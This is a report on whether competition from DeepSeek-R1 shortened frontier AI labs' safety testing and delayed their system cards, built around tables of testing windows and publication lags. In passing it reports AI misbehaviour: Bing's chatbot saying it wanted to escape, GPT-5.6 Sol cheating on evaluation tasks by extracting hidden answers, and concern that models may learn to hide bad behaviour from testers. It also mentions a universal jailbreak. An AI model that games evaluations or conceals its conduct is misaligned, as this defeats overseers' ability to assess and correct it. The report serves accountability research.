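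The journalist Garrison Lovely reported another altered promise in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025). Anthropic said in 2023 that it would define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels work. Anthropic later added that its current policy does set capability thresholds for level 4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered detailed tests to give early warning, which the current policy lacks. Either way, the October revision came three months before DeepSeek-R1, so R1 cannot have caused it. Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

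A separate complaint concerned the White House pledge. In early 2025, The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the Biden-era commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. It published a full card for Claude 4 in May, which supports that answer on the point that matters most here. In its report to the OECD on how it applies the G7 code, Anthropic also referred readers to a page of its website headed "Voluntary Commitments". The removal came soon after the change of administration in Washington, which is a more natural explanation than competition from China.

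### The argument from comparing companies

Anthropic twice published a model's system card on the day it released the model. If Anthropic felt pressure from DeepSeek, then that pressure was not enough on its own to make a company publish a card late or not at all.

OpenAI's record supports the same conclusion. The company released GPT-4.1 without a system card, then released o3 with one two days later. The competition cannot have changed much in two days, so OpenAI's view of which models deserved a card better explains the difference.

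DeepSeek could still have been a contributing cause. Suppose two companies bring a launch forward by two weeks. One has tested its model and written up the results throughout training, so it can still publish them on launch day. The other starts writing after the launch and publishes late. Pressure would have contributed to the second company's delay, even though the first published on time. xAI fits the second description better than Anthropic does, since xAI had already launched Grok-2 without safety results in August 2024.

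The comparison is weaker for testing time than for documentation. METR had only one week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that Anthropic may have hurried its outside testers too. If so, Anthropic's record is not evidence that pressure from DeepSeek was too weak to cause shorter testing.

### Whether Anthropic faced less pressure

Judging by its models' abilities, Anthropic had at least as much reason to worry about DeepSeek as OpenAI did. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* lists scores of 139 for DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, 133 for the model Anthropic had released the previous October, and 141 for OpenAI's December 2024 model. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, R1 scored 93% and Anthropic's October model 57%. Anthropic reached a combined score of 141 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks after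 R1 appeared. Epoch AI calculated the combined scores using later data, but Anthropic could see at the time that a rival had overtaken it in mathematics.

Anthropic was probably under less pressure to cut prices. Mowshowitz noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost the same as its predecessor, although DeepSeek charged much less. If Anthropic had expected to lose many customers over price, it would have had a strong reason to charge less. It sold mainly to businesses and software developers, and it promoted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the launch announcement as its best model for programming. It also had a free chatbot but was not competing for free users on the scale of OpenAI or Google.

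But selling to businesses does not guarantee good documentation. OpenAI built GPT-4.1 for developers, many of whom work for businesses, and released it without a system card. Companies that buy a model may care more about its price and how well it writes code than about its safety tests.

Anthropic's reputation may matter more. Its founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and Anthropic presents careful testing as one of the main ways it differs from competitors. A missing card would therefore have embarrassed Anthropic more than xAI, and Anthropic might have lost staff and customers. This gave it a commercial reason to publish on time, even if it was under as much pressure as its competitors to launch quickly.

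## Were there similar lapses before DeepSeek-R1?

Most of the lapses of spring 2025 had precedents before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. In May 2024, OpenAI compressed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and it published the system card almost three months after the launch. xAI launched Grok-2 without safety results, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash without a model card. Microsoft twice made a model available to the public without completing a required safety check.

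### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which became the main model behind ChatGPT in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had published the previous December. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some of the safety team had felt pressed to rush the tests to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. One of the Post's three unnamed sources said, "We basically failed at the process," and all three said the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

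A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed the main point. He said a single week had been enough for the team to complete the evaluations, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future. Fortune (2024) later put the testing time at nine days, also citing unnamed sources.

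The evidence of a rushed schedule is therefore stronger for GPT-4o than for o3. In April 2025, OpenAI defended its shorter testing of o3 as efficient. In 2024, the preparedness team member thought GPT-4o's tests had been adequate, but he conceded that fitting them into a week was "not the best way to do it".

OpenAI had at least prepared for the short schedule. The team member said he and the company's leaders had agreed on a fallback plan in April. OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the team found anything alarming in the new tests. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

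This kind of preparation can shorten testing but does less to speed up the interpretation of results. The team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse them.

The hurry probably did little harm, because GPT-4o was not very capable by later standards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model solved 19% of high-school-level hacking challenges and 1% of professional ones, even with ten attempts at each. It also failed all 100 trials of a test of whether it could copy itself and operate independently. OpenAI rated its risk as low in every category except persuasion, which was narrowly medium.

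The testing also lasted longer than a week. OpenAI wrote that it had run evaluations throughout development and a final round before launch. More than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries worked on successive versions between early March and late June. But by late June the public had been using the text version for about six weeks. Much of the later red-teaming concerned the voice features, which OpenAI had held back.

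METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after the text version was public. METR gave it 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model could scheme against its overseers with catastrophic results. Both findings were reassuring, but they came too late to influence the launch. A year later, Google likewise gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British government institute only after releasing it.

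The rush may not have been limited to GPT-4o. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet a shipping date. He resigned three months before GPT-4o came out, so he must have meant earlier products.

### The late card for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but its system card is dated 8 August, 87 days later. The equivalent delay for OpenAI's deep research tool in 2025 was 23 days.

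The loose wording of the White House pledge doesn't easily explain the delay. OpenAI wrote in the card that it was sharing the document "consistent with our voluntary commitments to the White House", so it evidently thought the pledge applied, even though GPT-4o only matched the previous model, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code (it was better with images and sound).

OpenAI's best defence is that it released GPT-4o in stages. Most of the system card's discussion of safety problems concerns speech, such as the risk that the model would imitate a user's voice. In August, OpenAI was still offering advanced voice mode only as a limited trial. A company could reasonably wait until it had tested these features before writing about them.

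However, most of the dangerous-capability evaluations covered text and images, and OpenAI wrote that it had completed a final round of them before launch. It could have published those results in May and added the section on voice in August.

OpenAI may not have published a system card for GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4o system card cites earlier cards for GPT-4 and for GPT-4's image features but mentions none for GPT-4 Turbo, even though it compares GPT-4 Turbo's medical knowledge with GPT-4o's. This is only indirect evidence, but if there was no card, GPT-4.1 was not the first widely used OpenAI model to go without one.

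### Tests on earlier versions of o1

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December. The full version had a system card on launch day, but critics complained that many of the results came from earlier versions of the model.

METR confirmed that this was true of its own tests. It had tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, not the released model or o1 pro, a version that used more computing power. OpenAI had disclosed in the card that METR used an earlier checkpoint, so it did not mislead anyone on this point. But readers could not learn from METR's results how well the released model would perform.

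METR's scores probably understated what even the checkpoint could do. METR tests whether a model can carry out long tasks by connecting it to software that lets it use tools, and a model may fail because it gets the format of a command wrong. METR classed about 70% of the failures it saw as spurious in this sense, though its staff said the definition was broad. They had been able to fix about half of such problems in previous models with little effort. If the same was true of o1, a little work after launch would have removed roughly a third of all its failures.

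METR had seen the preview version's performance improve substantially after a few days of work. A short test therefore tends to underestimate what a model can do, and a company deciding whether a model is safe needs to know the full extent of its abilities.

Safety testing on early versions goes back at least to GPT-4. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), OpenAI gave specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks access to early versions of that model. Testing early makes sense because a warning is most useful while the developer can still change the model. The problem is failing to repeat the important tests on the final version. A former OpenAI employee criticised the company in April 2025 for testing one checkpoint and releasing another, a practice that was by then at least several months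 old.

### Microsoft's missed checks

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products. In October 2023, it said that it and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed the most advanced models before release (AGORA, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*). By then, Microsoft had reportedly bypassed the board once.

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, who did not know they were using it. The main account comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who later discussed their work in an interview (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their finding that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the tests but later confirmed it.

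*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also reports that the test lacked the joint board's approval. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told its directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. The two accounts support each other, but they may rely on some of the same insiders.

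Microsoft had given a different impression in 2023, when it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The statement could be accurate but omit a later test with GPT-4.

The new Bing also had problems after Microsoft opened it to a limited set of users in February 2023. OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the chatbot might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Within weeks, the chatbot had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine (Fortune, 2023).

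Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the new Bing used GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until March. OpenAI published GPT-4's system card the same day it released the model, about five weeks after the first users got access to the new Bing.

Microsoft's other missed check was an accident. In April 2024, researchers at its Asian laboratory published WizardLM-2, a language model whose weights anyone could download, and withdrew it within hours. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new procedure well and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. An employee said in a news report quoted by Slashdot that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve a model before anyone published it.

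Microsoft corrected the mistake quickly but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that the model was "all over the internet" a week later. The missing test concerned offensive and violent content, so the case has little bearing on biological weapons or cyberattacks. But it shows that a company can miss a safety step because its staff don't know the rules, without pressure from a competitor.

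### Documentation lags before and after January 2025

| Model | First public release | Card published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | With the launch | 0 days (about five weeks after Bing) |
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | With the launch (one short table) | 0 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | No card at launch | No card |
| o1 | December 2024 | With the launch | 0 days |
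| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 15 April 2025 | About four months |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | *20 January 2025* | | |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | None by July 2025 | No card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | With the launch | 0 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None (some safety scores on 14 May) | No card |
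| o3 | 16 April 2025 | With the launch | 0 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | With the launch | 0 days |

The two longest measured lags, for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both began before R1 appeared. When OpenAI and Google did publish late cards for models released in spring 2025, they did so within about three weeks. These figures do not support the idea that the companies published on time before R1 and suddenly became late afterward.

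However, three models in the table had a late or missing card over a period of 22 months before R1, compared with four in less than three months afterwards. If that reflects a real increase in the rate, something changed in early 2025. But companies were also releasing models more often, which would lead to more late cards even if the share of models documented late stayed the same.

Thirteen models are too few to settle the question, and they were not chosen at random. Most are well-known models whose safety testing or documentation attracted attention, and a few are models whose cards were published on time, included for comparison. The table omits many routine releases, including all of Anthropic's before 2025, so the share of late cards in either period is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

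A much larger survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), points to a wider decline, though on different subjects. It examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released their models, and found that reporting on social effects was sparse and had declined for some subjects, including bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers said such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped sell the product or met a legal requirement. The survey excluded topics such as biological weapons, so it cannot show whether reporting on dangerous capabilities also declined.

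### Why earlier lapses were easier to miss

Companies had promised much less in 2022 and 2023 than they had by 2025. Microsoft's test in India came before the White House pledge, the G7 code and the Seoul commitments, so it could break only an internal rule. OpenAI launched GPT-4o eight days before the Seoul summit. In 2025, outsiders could compare a company's conduct with all three of these public texts and, in most cases, with the company's own safety framework.

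More people were also looking for lapses, and employees had become more willing to talk about them. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI staff signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn the public about risks. Some employees had presumably kept quiet until then. The details of the test in India took years to come out, and other lapses from that period may still be unknown.

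This makes the record before R1 look better than it was. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues noted that developers often evaluate dangerous capabilities under "intense time pressure", citing press reports from both 2024 and 2025.

### What was new in spring 2025

In 2024, companies had already cut testing to days, tested early versions of models, and published cards late or not at all, so DeepSeek cannot have started these practices. OpenAI's failure to publish results from fine-tuned versions probably also began before R1, since o1 was among the newer models for which it published none.

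The earlier lapses were worse in one respect. Microsoft reportedly released a model in India without an approval that its own rules required, and it accidentally did the same with WizardLM-2. There is no public evidence that any of the companies did this in spring 2025.

OpenAI's public explanation for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card seems to be new. It published GPT-4o's card late but accepted that it should publish one, whereas it argued that GPT-4.1 did not need one. Google may also have gone further than before when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card in March 2025. Its earlier delay involved a smaller, faster model.

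xAI's missed deadline for its safety framework was new only because the promise to publish one was.

The most important change was in the models' capabilities. Testing GPT-4o for only a week posed little danger because the model was far from being able to help anyone make a weapon. By spring 2025, the leading models were much closer to the companies' own danger thresholds, so habits from 2024 had become riskier, even where companies were no more careless than before.

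## Did outside testers get less time after DeepSeek-R1?

The published figures do not show that outside testers got less time after DeepSeek released R1. METR, the tester with the most publicly available dates, had up to two weeks with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and at least 15 days with o3 in April 2025. Testing periods were already short before R1, and Anthropic gave one of the shortest a year after it. But companies disclose so few of these figures that a cut for one tester or one model could easily have gone unnoticed.

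### The published windows

The best figures come from the developers and testers. OpenAI (2024) listed the dates of METR's access to o1-preview in that model's system card. OpenAI gave the number of days for GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) and for o3. METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025. But in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) did not state how long the evaluation took.

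The blogger miclchen collected further figures from system cards and testers' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI system did most of that research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the rows below based on these figures are less certain.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Testing window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Individual experts | Recruiting began about seven months before launch; length of access unknown | miclchen |
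| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | METR | None before the text version came out | GPT-4o's system card |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 14 days with an early version, 6 with o1-preview itself | OpenAI |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | *20 January 2025* | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
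| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account | OpenAI; miclchen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 6 May 2025 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | Google's June report |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before launch | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo | Less than a week each | miclchen |
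| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK institute; US institute | 8 days; one week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK institute; US institute | 3 working days; one week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (preview) | METR | Not stated | METR |

### Days of access and days of work

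Testers given two weeks may get much less than two weeks of useful testing. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a later one on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Except for some results on the early checkpoint, everything in the published report dates from after the bug warning. METR therefore had two days to produce new results for the preliminary report, and a few more days before publication.

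The company's review also takes up time. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review.

The version tested also matters. METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, so the window was 14, 12 or 6 days, depending on the version. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, a near-final o1-preview did worse than the final version, so anyone who tested only the near-final one would have underestimated the product. Given 12 attempts at each challenge, the near-final version solved 26.7% of high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and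 7.3%.

The table omits tests that may matter more than the ones it includes. The American and British institutes jointly tested a version of o1 before its full release in December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), but miclchen's list gives no duration for that test, so the table has no figure for either government institute from before R1. The list also gives no duration for the American institute's biology tests of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI listed in that model's card alongside SecureBio's. The British institute's testing time with Anthropic's models fell from 8 days in November 2025 to 3 working days in early 2026. If that was a real decline, it came about a year after R1.

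Testers also have limited staff. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluation reports for 2024, then five between 12 February and 16 April 2025. METR may have hired more people in the meantime, but it may also have had fewer working hours for each model. Two of the five reports were on DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which METR tested without the company's involvement. DeepSeek may therefore have reduced the time available for American models by giving METR more to test, which is different from putting pressure on OpenAI.

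### METR and OpenAI alone

Comparing one tester's work for one developer removes some of these problems, but the result still depends heavily on the starting point.

Testing time would have fallen by more than 90% between the six months the Financial Times reported for GPT-4 and METR's 15 days with o3, although the six months covered more than METR's work. Most of that fall also happened before R1, since METR had at most two weeks with o1-preview.

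If the comparison starts with GPT-4o, METR's testing time increased instead of decreasing. METR had no time with that model before the text version launched in May 2024, so every testing window since then has been longer.

The most useful baseline is o1-preview, the last OpenAI model before R1 for which METR's testing dates are public. Counting from first access to the end of testing or the first results, METR had 14 days for o1-preview, 7 for GPT-4.5, 15 for o3, 22 for GPT-5 and 10 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The figures vary but do not show a lasting fall after January 2025.

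Only GPT-4.5 might show an immediate effect, because OpenAI released it 38 days after R1. METR had half as much time to test it as it had for the o1-preview family, though a day more than it had for the o1-preview checkpoint itself. OpenAI also made less use of human red-teamers. Outside experts had red-teamed successive versions of the o1 models from early August to mid-September 2024. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused difficult prompts from the red-teaming of o3-mini and deep research, saying its models were still far from passing them. GPT-4.5 gave safe answers to 51% of one set and 46% of the other.

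Reusing prompts is faster, but it can't reveal a weakness that only the new model has. However, OpenAI had a reason for testing less that did not involve DeepSeek. It wrote in the card that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model" and scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most dangerous-capability tests.

OpenAI's main reasoning models make a fairer comparison. OpenAI describes the reasoning model in GPT-5 as the successor to o3, which followed o1. METR's access grew from 14 days for o1-preview to 15 for o3 and 22 for GPT-5. This series omits the full version of o1, because the length of METR's access to it is not public. METR published its o1 results on 31 January 2025, weeks after the launch. If it had a month with o1, then 15 days for o3 was a sharp cut.

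The same number of days can also mean a less thorough test, because the models were improving quickly. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Its estimate was about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, an hour and a half for o3, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR changed its tasks between estimates, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Longer tasks take longer to run and check, and a more capable model gives testers more to investigate. OpenAI might have lengthened the testing windows faster if it had faced less competition, but the dates aren't enough to tell.

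### What a short test misses

A model can fail a test because the scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, doesn't suit it. This sometimes happened with o1. Testers need time to read the failed attempts, adjust the scaffold and run the tests again.

METR's work on o1-preview shows how this process can change a model's test results. With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models already public. METR then adapted the scaffold, for example by having the model choose among several possible next steps, and o1-preview matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. The same changes helped other models less. According to OpenAI, METR thought that even after this work, only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected basic limits of the model.

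METR therefore reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the o1 models could do. Its scores showed only what testers had got the models to do so far, and the models might have been capable of more.

The scaffold can matter just as much for a later model. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks about two hours and 42 minutes long. When METR used OpenAI's Codex scaffold on a similar set of tasks, the estimate fell below an hour. A tester with time to try only one scaffold could have been wrong by a factor of nearly three.

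Checking the results by hand also takes time. An automated monitor flagged 27 of the model's attempts as possible cheating, and METR's staff judged that 14 were. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimate by about an hour. Reviewers also found seven faulty tasks, and excluding them raised the estimate by about 45 minutes. Neither correction changed METR's conclusion that the model posed little risk of the kinds METR was studying, but either could matter for a model close to a threshold.

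METR had less opportunity for such work with GPT-4.5. It ran what OpenAI called "quick experiments", using a scaffold designed for o1. Longterm Wiki's *METR’s GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations* reproduces a post in which METR wrote that GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks. But METR based this belief mainly on its general understanding of current models, and said that its tests and OpenAI's results could not on their own rule out all large-scale risks. One reason was that a company may use a model internally before the tests begin, and more days before a public launch would not remove that danger.

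After o3's launch, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted a similar warning from METR. METR said it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, and that it expected scores to be higher with more effort.

At least one outside tester declined to give a verdict on a model. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, before the launch on 5 February. According to a passage of Anthropic's system card quoted by miclchen, Apollo provided no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest. Declining was more honest than publishing a weak result, but Anthropic launched the model without Apollo's assessment.

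Testers can find a flaw within hours, but they also need a chance to check the fix. In April 2026, the British institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that worked across many types of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the institute could not properly test the final safeguards. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own checks.

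### How much time testers need

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, states in a passage quoted by miclchen that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" for substantially new systems. The European Union's guidance gives the same figure, which equals four calendar weeks. METR received GPT-5 exactly four weeks before launch but delivered its preliminary results after about three. Every other window in the table with a known number of days is shorter than four weeks.

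Twenty days is a rule of thumb, and not every model needs that long. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest improvement on GPT-5, so METR could build on the evaluation it had finished three months earlier. A longer window also burdens the developer, which must support the testers and may have to postpone a launch. The case for more time is strongest for a model that works in a new way, as o1-preview did. METR could not set an upper limit for that model, which came out four months before R1.

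The information testers can see may matter as much as the time they have. The AI review of GPT-5's reasoning also detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Testers might have learned less in three weeks without access to the reasoning than in one week with it.

METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but still did not get a clear result. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, another version that it called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR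 considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. More days with the same tasks would not have solved this problem, because METR needed tasks that were longer and harder to cheat on.

METR also worried that further training might make models better at hiding bad behaviour. It called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because an outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems. It now proposes studying developers' internal incidents and assessing whether AI agents inside a company could cause serious harm without anyone noticing. METR dates its risk assessment exercises to February and March 2026 and to August to October 2026, far longer periods than any of its known testing windows.

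OpenAI gained testing time for GPT-5.6 in another way. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it first released the models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Outside experts tested the safeguards during the preview, and OpenAI called the whole process its "most extensive evaluation period yet". Testing during a preview can still protect the wider public, as long as the company is willing to delay the general release if testers find something serious.

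## What evidence links the lapses to DeepSeek?

A week after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to bring some releases forward, so DeepSeek had some effect on OpenAI's plans. But no executive, employee or outside tester appears to have named DeepSeek as the reason for a shorter test or a missing system card. The claim that DeepSeek caused these lapses comes mainly from news outlets that retold the Financial Times story about o3.

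People who blame competition for the lapses may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

- DeepSeek caused the lapses. The best support would be a plan from before 20 January 2025 for longer tests or a punctual card, and a sign that the company dropped it because of R1.
- Rivalry in general caused them. Statements from staff who blame competitors as a group would support this, as would similar lapses from before R1.
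- DeepSeek sharpened an existing rivalry, which then caused them. This requires evidence that a company moved a launch forward after R1 and that safety work suffered as a result.

Timing alone is poor evidence that DeepSeek intensified the rivalry. Although this explanation is the easiest to believe, almost any hurried launch after January 2025 would fit it.

### Altman's promise to bring releases forward

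On 27 January 2025, Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* quotes him as saying it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and "we will pull up some releases." This is the clearest public statement connecting an American company's release dates with DeepSeek.

However, Altman did not identify the releases or explain how OpenAI would bring them forward. A company can launch a model early without harming safety if it has already finished the tests. BGR guessed he might mean o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled, but OpenAI did not release it until 16 April, eleven weeks later.

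OpenAI released o3-mini four days after the post, but R1 seems to have made little difference to the model's schedule. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December 2024, and on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said it was a couple of weeks away. It launched two weeks later, on 31 January, with a system card. OpenAI may have had little testing left to cut when R1 came out, so this case does not show that the company would have resisted pressure earlier in a model's development.

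Deep research fits the DeepSeek explanation better. OpenAI launched it on 2 February, six days after Altman's post, and published its card 23 days late. This is roughly what would have happened if OpenAI had moved the launch forward before finishing the card. But there is no public record of OpenAI's original planned launch date, so outsiders can't tell whether it moved the launch.

Late cards were also normal enough at OpenAI to need no special explanation. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to "continue to publish" its findings on dangerous capabilities with each frontier release. It gave GPT-4o and deep research as past examples, although both cards were weeks or months late. OpenAI apparently didn't see these delays as unusual.

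On 31 January, a Reddit user asked Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans for future models. He replied that OpenAI would produce better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). A smaller lead is a reason to hurry, because a company far ahead of its rivals can spend an extra month on testing and still launch first. His reply supports the view that DeepSeek sharpened the rivalry, though he was describing the market and, as reported, did not mention testing.

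He was more specific about openness, saying he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy, although some colleagues disagreed and it was not the company's highest priority. Later that year, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss after testing a version it had trained for malicious use. If DeepSeek encouraged that release, it also led OpenAI to run a kind of safety test whose results were missing from the o3 card.

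### How DeepSeek entered the story about o3

The blogger Bernie Goldbach copied an April 2025 FT article about OpenAI's shorter safety tests into *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. In his copy, people familiar with the matter blame "competitive pressures". The copied text describes OpenAI as racing against Meta, Google and xAI, and does not mention DeepSeek.

Goldbach may have left something out, but other outlets' summaries support his version. The Decoder and City AM listed the same three rivals, while Semafor named none. The FT introduced its list with "such as" and "including", so it did not rule out other competitors.

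The FT's sources also may not have named any company. Only the words "competitive pressures" are clearly theirs, and the newspaper may have added Meta, Google and xAI as examples. Their account is therefore stronger evidence of pressure from competition in general than of pressure from any particular company.

The people the FT quoted on the subject did not name a competitor either. One person testing o3 said that OpenAI wanted the technology out faster "because there is more demand for it", which suggests pressure from customers at least as much as from competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies were "under lots of pressure to race each other".

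The coverage seems to have first mentioned DeepSeek on 11 April, in Investing.com's summary. The outlet wrote that OpenAI was racing to maintain its competitive edge, "especially amid heightened competition from new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek". Investing.com credited the claims about testing to the FT but gave no source for this sentence, which reads like background from its own writer.

Three days later, the technology site ZDNET attributed the connection to the FT's sources. The security company JikGuard reposted its article, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). According to ZDNET, the sources blamed the rush on OpenAI wanting to stay ahead of its rivals, particularly now that companies "like Chinese AI startup DeepSeek" were winning users with open-weight models. A reader would reasonably conclude that insiders had blamed DeepSeek. TechBriefly (2025) repeated the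 attribution in similar words the same day.

| Account | Rivals named | Who connects them with the rush |
|---|---|---|
| FT article, as copied by Goldbach | Meta, Google, xAI | Unnamed sources blame competition; the examples may be the FT's |
| Investing.com | "Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek" | Investing.com |
| Semafor | None | Nobody |
| The Decoder | Meta, Google, xAI | The FT's sources, according to The Decoder |
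| City AM | Google, Meta, xAI | City AM |
| ZDNET, as reposted by JikGuard | DeepSeek | The FT's sources, according to ZDNET |
| TechBriefly | DeepSeek | The FT's sources, according to TechBriefly |

ZDNET credited the insiders' remarks to the FT, and nothing in its article suggests that it spoke to them itself. It also quoted Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, who discussed the need for more outside testing and did not mention DeepSeek.

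More likely, the ZDNET writer added context about the market and joined it to the sources' complaint in a single sentence. ZDNET may have taken the idea from Investing.com, since both wrote that OpenAI wanted to "maintain" its edge and then introduced DeepSeek with "especially". The writer could equally have thought of it independently, because DeepSeek was the best-known new competitor that spring.

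DeepSeek may still have been relevant to o3. The people who complained to the FT may have had it in mind, and OpenAI knew about R1. But the retellings are not separate evidence, because they all go back to one article, and Goldbach's copy of it does not mention DeepSeek.

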